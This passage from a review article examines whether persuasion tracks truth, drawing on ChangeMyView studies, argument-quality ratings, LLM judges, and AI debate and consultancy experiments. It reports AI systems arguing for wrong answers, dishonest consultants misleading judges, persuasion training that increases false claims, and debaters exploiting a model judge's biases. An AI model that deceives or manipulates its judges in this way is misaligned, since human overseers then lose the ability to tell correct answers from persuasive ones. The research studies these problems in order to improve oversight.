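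The comparison also puts the language features at somewhat of a disadvantage. A program given only the text must make the same prediction for every voter in a debate, so in the politics debates it could not have exceeded 75.4% accuracy even with perfect information about the arguments. Most of the language features were also simple counts, which are a poor measure of how well anyone reasoned. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) found that adding features describing how the claims and their support fit together significantly improved predictions of the results.

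The points are a reason to instruct judges carefully in AI debate. A judge who is asked who argued better may reward the side they already agreed with, even if the debate did not affect their beliefs.

### Strong material and good delivery

A debater can win because of good material or good delivery. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the two using transcripts of 118 debates from Intelligence Squared U.S., a series in which panels of experts argue before a live audience. The audience votes before and after each debate, and the side that gains more votes wins, so a side gets no credit for having been popular at the start.

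Their program divided each debate into about 14 topics and treated each one as either strong or weak for each side. In a debate about abolishing the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people is a strong topic for the abolitionists. The program had no labels for topic strength, so it searched for the combination of topic strengths and language features that best accounted for who won. It found, for instance, that speakers said "we" more often on strong topics and "you" more often on weak ones. It could then use the language of a new debate to estimate which topics were strong.

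This program predicted 73.7% of the winners. A program that used the same language features without topic strength predicted 66.1%, and one that used only applause and laughter predicted 58.5%. There were only 118 debates, so the gain from topic strength amounts to nine more correct predictions, and other versions of the program scored as low as 67.8%.

The program learns which arguments are strong from who won, so "strong" has much the same problem here as in Petty and Cacioppo's experiments. Wang and colleagues therefore asked three people to read arguments from 20 of the debates without knowing the results. The readers rated 44.4% of the winners' topics as strong but only 30.1% of the losers'. They often disagreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but all three found more strong topics on the winning side. This is some of the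 better evidence from public debates that audiences respond to what speakers say and not just how they say it.

But a side can have strong material without being right. In a debate about whether to admit 100,000 Syrian refugees to the United States, one side said eight in ten of the Syrians its organization had resettled were working within six months. The other said resettling a family in America costs about 13 times as much as resettling it closer to home. The program rated the topic as strong for both sides, and both statements could be true.

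Debaters also choose what to talk about. When winners changed the subject, they moved to a topic that was strong for them 61.4% of the time, compared with 53.6% for losers. A debater defending a false answer can likewise steer toward true facts that favor it.

### Ten years of prediction

Language models are barely better than the early programs at picking winners on ChangeMyView, though they have become far more capable since 2016. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) tested five models on the same 807 pairs. Models shown both replies together tended to pick the second regardless of content, so the researchers had them score each reply separately. The models were right 54% to 57% of the time when they saw only the replies, and 59% to 62% when they also saw the original post.

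In the best method, a language model scored each reply on six techniques, including justification, oversimplification and attacks on someone's reputation, and a small neural network learned to pick the winner from those scores. With OpenAI's o3 as the language model, accuracy was 64.5%, about the same as the 65.1% achieved using word overlap in 2016.

Hoang and colleagues report a much higher figure. They had models rate each reply on features such as how interesting and how shareable it was, then trained a classifier on the ratings. With ratings from Google's Gemma 2, the classifier was right 82.7% of the time, although Gemma 2 was right only 56.9% of the time when they asked it directly which reply was more persuasive. Leaked labels may explain the higher figure. They write that the model received the replies in pairs, "one labeled positive, one negative." If the prompt included those labels,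 the model could have used them to give the winning replies higher ratings. The experiment needs repeating with the labels hidden before the result can count as progress.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) gave eight models a harder task. Each model saw one reply at a time and had to say whether that reply would change the poster's view. Half of the 6,032 replies had earned a delta. The best model, GPT-5.5, judged about 59% of the replies correctly, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

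The text may not contain enough information to predict which reply will persuade the poster, because that also depends on what the poster already knows, how much they care about the issue and which replies they read. If so, even someone who judged the arguments perfectly would often pick the wrong reply.

However, the models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so their mistakes were not random. Both people and models favored longer replies and replies with links. But replies that used different words from the original post did better with people and worse with models, and confident words such as "certainly" helped only with people. A debater trained on a model judge's verdicts could therefore learn different tricks from one trained on human verdicts, and adding more model judges might not expose those tricks.

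The model's errors also depended on its instructions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the part of the poster, 37.6% of its judgments were false acceptances of replies that had failed, and 8% were false rejections of replies that had succeeded. When it played an outside observer predicting the poster's reaction, the figures were almost exactly reversed. Experimenters who use a model judge could therefore make it look too easy or too hard to persuade by changing a few lines of its prompt.

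### Stories and concessions

Other recent research uses language models to label what people do in their replies rather than to predict the winner. Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, had seven students mark stories in 620 posts and comments, trained models on the students' answers, and applied the models to 963,253 comments from the forum. Comments that were more like stories won more deltas, even after allowing for length and differences between authors. An increase of one standard deviation in the story score multiplied the odds of a delta by 1.57. About 1.1% of comments earn one, so a typical comment's chance would rise to roughly 1.8%. Making the reader curious about missing details had the largest effect of the features they tested.

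Earlier studies of the same forum, including one by the same group, had found little or no benefit from stories. Some of the new results also depend on how Nabhani and colleagues measured a feature. Comments that contained surprise did better than comments that didn't, but when the researchers measured the degree of surprise, comments with more of it tended to receive fewer deltas.

A story can sometimes be evidence rather than just a cue. One poster claimed that "be yourself" is totally useless advice. A challenger described trying to act like the person each date wanted. Parents, friends and finally a date all gave the challenger the same advice, and things got easier once it sank in. The story won a delta, which was reasonable because one case of the advice helping refutes the claim that it is useless to everyone. However, the story would be poor evidence that the advice usually works.

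Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, used a language model to label ten kinds of strategy. Conceding a point was the best predictor of a delta, followed by showing empathy. Challenging the poster's assumptions and changing the subject predicted fewer deltas. Using logic and evidence also predicted fewer, though to a smaller extent.

The labels show only whether a reply used evidence, not whether it used it well, so this result does not refute the view that good arguments win. People may also concede more readily when they already half agree with the poster. The result on concessions seems to conflict with O'Keefe's finding that speakers who raise an objection without refuting it are slightly less persuasive. The audience may explain the difference. On ChangeMyView, challengers concede points to the person they want to persuade, whereas a debater who concedes a point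 to an opponent may only give the judge a reason to vote for the other side.

Freeborn and colleagues also stopped discussions partway through and asked two Llama 3.1 models how likely a delta was. Even after the researchers adjusted the forecasts using some of the real outcomes, both models did slightly worse than a forecast based on the average rate.

### Why a delta is not a correct verdict

A delta is good evidence that one person changed their view, because the poster has to say so and explain why. A missing delta is harder to interpret, because the poster may have moved slightly, already been persuaded by someone else, or never read the reply. Chen and colleagues add that a delta can mark anything from a small concession to a complete change of mind.

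The people in these datasets also chose to take part. ChangeMyView's posters have accepted that they may be wrong and asked for counterarguments, so they are probably easier to persuade than most people. Researchers running AI debates might recruit judges with the same attitude, but a judge who is open to argument is not necessarily good at telling which arguments are sound.

None of these correlations shows that a feature persuades people, and Tan and colleagues explicitly make no causal claims. Replies with links may win because the links are convincing, or because people who know a subject well are more likely to have links to share. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning posters to see the same reply with or without its links. Without such an experiment, nobody can say whether adding links to a bad argument would help a debater win more often.

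The biggest limitation of this evidence for AI debate is that a delta doesn't depend on who was right. If a poster gives up a true belief because of a misleading reply, the challenger earns the same delta as for correcting a false one. Many posts also have no agreed answer. Of the posts that Chen and colleagues studied, 28% made claims of fact, 45% made value judgments and 27% argued for or against a policy.

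Nobody appears to have checked whether the winning side was factually correct in the ChangeMyView, Debate.org or Intelligence Squared debates. Hoang and colleagues came closest by having models rate how accurate and credible each ChangeMyView reply seemed, though even a good rating of this kind would not show whether the reply was true. The rating was consistently among the least useful features for predicting deltas, whereas perceived truth best explained persuasion in the experiments by Fay and colleagues. Hoang and colleagues suggest that replies on the forum may differ too little in accuracy for it to matter.

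Experiments on AI debate avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. For example, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges with different prior beliefs on claims about COVID-19. Researchers could do something similar with the forum by checking which posters were right in posts that make factual claims, including those that earned no deltas. If truth has an advantage there, posters who were right should have kept their views more often than posters who were wrong.

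## What argument-quality scores measure

A delta on ChangeMyView shows that a reply persuaded someone, but not that it was a good argument. Researchers in argument mining, the field that builds programs to find and assess arguments in text, have tried to measure quality directly by asking people to rate arguments. If raters can score an argument's cogency separately from its persuasiveness, researchers can check which one better predicts who wins debates.

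### Fifteen scores for one argument

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) introduced the most widely used rating scheme in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. They surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle onward and grouped the qualities of a good argument under cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness.

Raters score cogency as a whole, then score the acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises separately. Effectiveness is whether the argument persuades its audience. Raters also score five features that may help it persuade: the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a style that suits the issue, and a sensible order. Reasonableness is whether the argument helps to settle the issue in a way the audience can accept. It depends on whether people would accept the use of such an argument, whether it moves the discussion toward a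 conclusion, and whether it answers likely objections. Raters also score overall quality, which brings the total to 15 scores.

An argument can do well on some dimensions of quality and badly on others. For example, Wachsmuth and colleagues discuss the argument that everyone, even a murderer, has an inalienable right to life, so an execution violates that right. The argument is clear and its conclusion follows, but a reader who is angry about a particular murder may reject the premise.

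None of the 15 scores measures correctness. In formal logic, a sound argument must have true premises, but Wachsmuth and colleagues require only that a premise be rationally worthy of belief, because its truth is often unclear. They tried the scheme on posts from online debate sites. One post in favor of banning plastic water bottles stated that "big companies get 1000% of the profit," but two of the three expert raters gave its premises the top score for acceptability.

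### How far raters agree

Those three experts, all authors of the paper, scored 320 posts on 16 issues from 1 (low) to 3 (high). All three considered 304 of the posts to be arguments. To measure agreement, Wachsmuth and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

The alpha reported for each quality is that of the two raters who agreed most. It ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. At 0.51, two raters disagree about half as much as they would by chance, and at 0.26 about three quarters as much. At least two of the three experts gave the same score to between 87.5% and 98% of the posts, depending on the quality, but if three people chose at random among three scores, at least two would match 78% of the time.

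The experts had also practiced before the main study. Seven of the paper's authors first tried the scheme on 20 comments, where no alpha exceeded 0.22, and then rewrote the guidelines.

In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), Romberg, Maurer and colleagues recalculated agreement using every rater instead of the best pair. They also included students and crowd workers (people paid small sums for online tasks) who had rated the same 304 posts.

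| Raters | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Students | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Crowd workers | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| All three groups | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

One rater's score therefore predicts another's poorly, especially outside a small group of specialists. Averaging many ratings helps if the differences are random, but not if groups of raters value different things in an argument.

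### Whether raters can separate cogency from effectiveness

The experts' scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, so an expert who considered a post logical mostly considered it persuasive too. Effectiveness correlated much more strongly with whether the premises were sufficient (0.73) than with clarity (0.35) or emotional appeal (0.31).

The correlation between cogency and persuasiveness may not show that good reasons persuade people, because the experts only estimated whether a post would persuade its audience. An expert who finds the reasons sufficient will probably expect others to as well. Raters may also form a general impression of a post and let it influence every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. In addition, Wachsmuth and colleagues deliberately included good and bad posts, and a confused post is likely to be both illogical and unpersuasive. Capable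 debaters would differ much less in general competence, so the correlation could be far lower among them.

The raters in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) also had trouble telling the finer qualities apart, even though they had advanced degrees in linguistics. The researchers therefore asked only for scores for cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality, which they collected for 5,285 texts from debate forums, a question-and-answer site and restaurant reviews. In the debate forums, an argument's length correlated at 0.44 with its cogency score and 0.40 with its effectiveness score. These correlations don't prove bias, because longer arguments have room for more reasons. Still, the cogency score, which was meant to capture logic, was at least as closely tied to length as the effectiveness score, which was meant to capture persuasion.

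### Choosing the more convincing argument

Many researchers avoid these definitions by showing people two arguments and asking which is more convincing. *What makes a convincing argument?* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016) analyzed 26,000 explanations that crowd workers gave for such choices across 9,111 pairs of arguments. In one pair, both writers claimed that advancing the common good is better than personal pursuits. One listed people honored for doing so, including Thomas Edison and Martin Luther King Jr., and the other wrote that it is better to give than to receive. The crowd workers preferred the list, which they considered more credible and better thought through.

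The two arguments in each pair support the same side of an issue, so a preference between them can show which is better made but not whether people choose the right side.

*Argumentation Quality Assessment* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), which Habernal and Gurevych also co-wrote, compared these choices with the expert scores for 736 pairs. The crowd's preferences matched the experts' cogency and effectiveness scores equally well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.59 for both. Leaving ties aside, the experts and the crowd favored the same argument in about four pairs out of five. Overall quality scores matched slightly better, at 0.64. If the experts had managed to score persuasiveness separately from logic, their effectiveness scores should have been better than their cogency scores at predicting which argument people found more convincing.

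The crowd's reasons don't show which of the two mattered either. The most common label, which applied to 536 of the 736 pairs, was that the preferred argument had more details, facts or examples, *or* better reasoning. This label combines extra detail, which can be a mere cue, with better reasoning, which is part of cogency.

Wachsmuth and colleagues also asked crowd workers to score the 304 posts on all 15 qualities. They split the workers into two groups and averaged five ratings per post in each. The effectiveness scores from one group had an alpha of 0.27 with the experts' scores, and those from the other had an alpha of −0.06, slightly worse than chance. Five lay ratings per argument are evidently too few to measure effectiveness.

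### What IBM's ratings reward

IBM built larger collections of ratings while developing Project Debater, a system that debated people live. For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), its researchers collected scores for about 5,300 arguments by asking raters to consider each one for use in a persuasive speech. They expected this to lead raters to favor efficient phrasing and penalize typing errors.

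*A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) presents 30,497 arguments of at most 210 characters on 71 topics. Ten crowd workers per argument said whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, regardless of their own opinion on the topic. The claim that racial profiling "unfairly targets minorities and the poor" received the maximum score of 1. An argument for subsidizing student loans "for reach excelent education" received 0.05. The second argument does little more than repeat the proposal, so it may deserve a low score, but its poor spelling and grammar probably lowered its score too.

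Workers agreed very little on this question, with an average kappa of 0.12. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because the same workers had a kappa of 0.83 on which side each argument supported. When Gretz and colleagues split the ten ratings of each argument into two sets of five, the scores from the two sets had a correlation of 0.42. Averaging therefore recovers some shared standard, but much of a score depends on who did the rating.

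Lauscher and colleagues tried to identify this standard. They trained a program on their own quality ratings, ran it on IBM's arguments and compared its predictions with IBM's scores. They concluded that IBM's raters had mostly responded to effectiveness. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) reports that hand ratings of 100 of the arguments also suggested this. But in the comparison that worked best, the program's effectiveness predictions correlated with IBM's scores at 0.336 and its cogency predictions at 0.331. That gap is far too small to show which of the two the raters valued, and it looks more like another case where the scores barely differ.

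### When disagreement is information

Researchers usually treat disagreement between raters as noise and average the ratings. Gretz and colleagues also gave less weight to raters who tended to disagree with the others. Romberg and colleagues argue instead for perspectivism, which means keeping individual ratings and studying who gave them, because people with different backgrounds can reasonably judge the same argument differently.

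An average score can hide disagreement between judges. Lauscher and colleagues describe a post whose writer defends censorship, but explains that doing so is compulsory under a government without free speech, and adds that if everyone believed the leader there would be no need for firing squads. Three linguists scored its effectiveness as 1, 5 and 2 out of 5. The one who gave it 1 had taken the post literally, while the one who gave it 5 thought the irony made the writer's real point very well. None of them chose "medium", the rating closest to their average of 2.7.

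Differences between groups can be just as large. Romberg and colleagues calculated that a program that perfectly predicted the experts' average effectiveness scores for the 304 posts would miss the students' averages by 0.71 points on a scale from 1 to 3. A debater trained to please one group could therefore do poorly with the other. Researchers often cannot check for this, because only 24 of the 103 datasets that Romberg and colleagues reviewed include individual ratings.

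Romberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement comes from mistakes or ambiguous texts, but they did not try to separate it from real differences of opinion. Researchers could do so by asking the same people again some weeks later, because a considered opinion should be more stable than a mistake.

How much researchers should worry about disagreement also depends on what they want to measure. Persuasiveness depends on the audience, so an argument may deserve a high score from one reader and a low score from another. But when two judges disagree about why Pashkov sold the arms, at least one of them is wrong. Perspectivism, which keeps conflicting opinions, therefore suits ratings of persuasiveness better than verdicts on questions of fact.

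### Language models as raters

Language models can rate arguments far more cheaply than people can. An early test, *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), compared their scores with human ones on the same 15 qualities. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) instead asked 12 openly available models which of two arguments was better in logic, in rhetoric or in helping to resolve the issue. They checked the answers against 13,952 choices by crowd workers.

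To turn these choices into a ranking, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ such that

P(argument *i* beats argument *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, agreed with the crowd's choices with a kappa of 0.49. Its rankings correlated with the human rankings at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the type of correlation.

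It is hard to say how good this agreement is, because only one person judged each pair. If two people would agree no better than the model and the crowd did, the model is already as reliable as a human rater. The models were consistent, changing at most 7.75% of their answers across three runs, but a model that always preferred the longer argument would be consistent too.

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used a better human benchmark. The study gave 23 models a set of 631 opening speeches, each about 600 words long, which IBM had collected to evaluate Project Debater. Expert human debaters delivered 152 of the speeches, and older automated systems produced the rest, some by stringing together arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

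The researchers replaced one person in each pair of human raters with a model and measured agreement again. Some models agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed with them slightly more. Larger models generally ranked the speeches more like people did, although OpenAI's o3 did worse than its general ability would suggest.

Even models that ranked the speeches much as people did used the scale differently. Qwen-2.5-72B and people both gave the human experts' speeches about 4 on average. But Qwen gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. This would matter little if a judge only had to pick the better speech, but training that uses the size of the scores as a reward would exaggerate the difference between the speeches.

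Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. Five of the best model raters all scored them above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so the result shows what models prefer, not necessarily what would persuade an audience. The format also favored GPT-4.1, whose speeches had paragraphs, an introduction, three arguments and a summary, while the experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for tidy style may explain some of the difference in scores.

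### Better ratings but fewer wins

None of the people or models who rated quality in these studies were judging a debate between opposing sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured both argument quality and who won, and the two measures gave different results.

The researchers started with 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times, then again in different words. They treated a stable answer as the model's belief and dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

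The models then debated one another on these questions, with three turns each of about 200 words, and every model argued both for and against its own beliefs. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Carro and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which

P(debater 1 beats debater 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, o3 had the highest rating, 111, and Gemini the lowest, −88, so the formula gives o3 a 76% chance of beating Gemini. When Carro and colleagues calculated separate ratings for each model, all four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The same was true in consultancies, where they had no opponent.

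To rate quality, another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments that the same debater had made for opposite sides of a question. It was not told which side the debater believed. GPT-5-chat more often chose the argument *against* the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. These arguments also included attacks on the opponent slightly more often.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the debaters may resemble human liars, who have to work harder and often tell longer, more elaborate stories. They add that nobody knows whether this comparison holds for AI systems. A simpler explanation is that the side a model rejects is often harder to defend, so the model needs more examples and facts to make a case.

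The models may also have won more often when they argued for their beliefs because those sides were easier to defend. On average, the judge picked the same side in 84.5% of its verdicts on a question, whichever models were debating, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. If the judge and the debaters share most of their moral opinions, a debater arguing for its belief is usually also arguing for the judge's. The trainer who considers lying about certifications is a likely example. Having every model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but one side can still be easier to defend. A better test of belief would compare two models defending the same side when only one of them believes it.

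The judge's verdicts also varied with speaking order. In debates where the sides took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in almost every pairing. That speaker could reply to the first in every round and had the last word.

Carro and colleagues also told the debaters that the judge had a particular character, such as a vindictive person who favors vigilante justice, and chose characters likely to disagree with the debater's beliefs. When the models could choose a side, they often switched to the one this judge would prefer. The real judge had no such character and was instructed to be objective. Debaters arguing against their beliefs may therefore have written confidently for a judge they expected to agree, while those arguing for their beliefs tried to win over a judge they expected to disagree. This could have affected both the ratings and the verdicts.

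In the experiment, the side whose arguments were rated higher on clarity, relevance and evidence lost more often, so those ratings cannot stand in for persuasiveness. This does not necessarily contradict the correlation of 0.81 between the experts' ratings of cogency and effectiveness, because the experts only estimated how persuasive the posts were, whereas Carro and colleagues counted wins.

This result does not show that judges prefer less cogent arguments. GPT-5-chat did not rate whether the premises were sufficient for the conclusion, and an argument can be clear, relevant and full of examples without supporting its conclusion. GPT-5-chat also compared single arguments, while a different model read whole debates and gave the verdicts, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models. The questions had no agreed answers, so the results cannot show whether the better-rated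 arguments or the winning ones were more often correct. To find out, researchers would need debates on questions with known answers, with the same judges giving the verdicts and rating each argument's cogency.

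## Whether an opponent makes persuasion track the truth

In most experiments on AI persuasion, one model talks to one person without an opponent, as in a consultancy, and researchers measure how far the person's opinion moves. Debates on questions with known answers can be used to test whether an opponent changes how much being correct helps a debater persuade.

### One speaker and many claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used a model with web search to check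 466,769 factual claims the persuading models had made. Its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those given by professional fact-checkers.

Instructions and training made the biggest difference. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, and one told to rely on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Training models to persuade increased the effect by up to 51%. In one method, a model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made two open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points.

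Hackenburg and colleagues trace much of this to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. When they compared prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested. When told to use information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A listener therefore heard roughly twice as many true claims and over four times as many false ones.

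The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Falsehoods look more like a byproduct of making so many claims. This is only mildly reassuring, because it suggests that listeners gave a false claim about as much weight as a true one.

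Later experiments support that reading. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including four world champions in competitive debating. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. The AI beat even debaters who had practiced against it, by about four points. That lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, which cut its claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

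Neither set of experiments shows whether people ended up right, because political opinions have no agreed correct answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions that do, on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each participant discussed five questions with an AI assistant. An assistant that had argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations still won people over 48% of the time in the fifth, about as often as one that had always argued for the right answer (38%). When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%, but a judge in AI debate can't count on such feedback. Arguing for the truth helped an assistant only when people were already very confident in their own answer.

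### Debates about a story the judge can skim

Many experiments on the effect of an opponent have used the reading test from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Its passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many are science fiction stories. People who had read the whole passage wrote the multiple-choice questions. Readers with enough time answered 93.5% of them correctly, but readers in a hurry could answer only about half. The question about Pashkov and the Cubans comes from this test.

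In the first of these experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three excerpts from the passage. Writers earned five times the bonus when they persuaded a judge to choose a wrong answer. The judges, 194 online workers, could look at the passage for only 90 seconds.

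About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with excerpts added, and 71.7% with both excerpts and arguments. The remaining questions showed the same pattern. Judges also favored the side with more material, and each extra excerpt raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 4.2 percentage points. The excerpts seem to have helped by showing judges where to look, and the arguments gave no further help.

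The two writers had worked separately, so neither could point out the other's mistakes. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The 16 judges, picked for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment. With excerpts alone, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also saw arguments and counterarguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that was not significant. Stronger rewards for abstaining when unsure made the two conditions almost equal.

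One exchange shows how little a single rebuttal may achieve. The question was what mattered most to an alien ship that had captured some humans. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one named bounty hunters instead. The honest writer noted that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opposing writer called this argument deceptive for leaving out the masters' ill intent, and the honest writer had no turn to reply. A judge who has only skimmed the story can't easily confirm that it never mentions bounty hunters.

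These results are evidence against short debates, but they don't test debate on questions that judges struggle to answer alone, where it should matter most. The judges could read part of the story themselves and were already right about three times in four.

### Human debaters and a story the judge never sees

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters, consultants and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which they questioned a lone consultant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. The scoring rule penalized judges for each extra round, and a judge who stopped at once with a 50% guess would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so they scored lower with a consultant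 than they would have by guessing immediately.

The difference came largely from consultants defending the wrong answer, who deceived judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges decided wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Debate largely removes this problem because the opponent has a strong incentive to present that evidence.

Judges' mistakes had other causes. In 46% of the debates they judged wrongly, the honest debater had not presented important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument. In 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition the judge held, and in 25%, the judge had stopped the debate after a single round. These percentages describe only about two dozen debates, and they overlap because one debate could have several faults.

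Michael and colleagues expect skill to raise judges' accuracy in debate and lower it in consultancy, because better debaters would overlook less evidence and better consultants would hide more. They compared people with GPT-4 in the same roles. With GPT-4, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. With people, accuracy was higher in debates and lower in consultancies, as predicted, but neither difference was statistically significant.

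GPT-4 also differed from the students in more than skill. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one, because it lied so badly that they could tell. The comparison therefore shows the effect of replacing a poor liar with a good one. It doesn't show the broader effect of improving both sides of an argument.

### The same kind of debate between models

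In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models and varied how persuasive they were. They again used hard questions about science fiction stories, and only the debaters could read the story. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per round for each debater. Consultants could write up to 300, so that judges read about the same amount in debate and consultancy. Software marked quotations that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

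In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument. Another copy of the model, which had no access to the story, picked the draft it rated most likely to convince a judge. This selection never used the answer key. The table gives judge accuracy.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

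Debate raised the model judge's accuracy by 28 percentage points over guessing, compared with six for consultancy and roughly 44 for reading the story. People were more accurate than the model under every protocol, and they still scored ten points higher with debate than with consultancy. The human results for the two protocols come from 953 judgments on 47 questions. The 21 human judges were chosen from 30 recruits for how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. The figure for people without help comes from a separate experiment on 24 questions, so comparisons with it are rougher.

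Combining verdicts helped most in debates. Taking a majority vote among several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on the same debate raised accuracy by about four points. It slightly lowered accuracy in consultancies, where a consultant who misled the model judge once tended to mislead it again. Among human judges, giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Some of the mistakes in debates therefore averaged out when verdicts were combined.

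### Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which depend only on who wins. They then used the answer key to give each debater two more ratings, one for when it defended the correct answer and one for when it defended the incorrect one. The Elo formula converts these two ratings into the chance that the correct side wins when a debater faces a copy of itself.

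If the correct side has a 200-point advantage, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 76%. A 100-point advantage gives 64%, and no advantage gives 50%.

Greater persuasiveness makes the judge more accurate only if it raises the debater's rating on the correct side more than its rating on the incorrect side. If better writing added 100 points to both ratings, the debater would beat more of its rivals, but a judge watching it debate a copy of itself would be no more accurate.

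To test this, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models by varying how many drafts each debater chose from and whether it revised them after criticism. Debaters with higher overall ratings also had a larger gap between their ratings when arguing for correct answers and when arguing for incorrect ones. On a separate set of 400 questions, where the same debater argued both sides, judges were more accurate when that debater had a higher rating. This was true of all three judges, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, although stronger judges were more accurate throughout.

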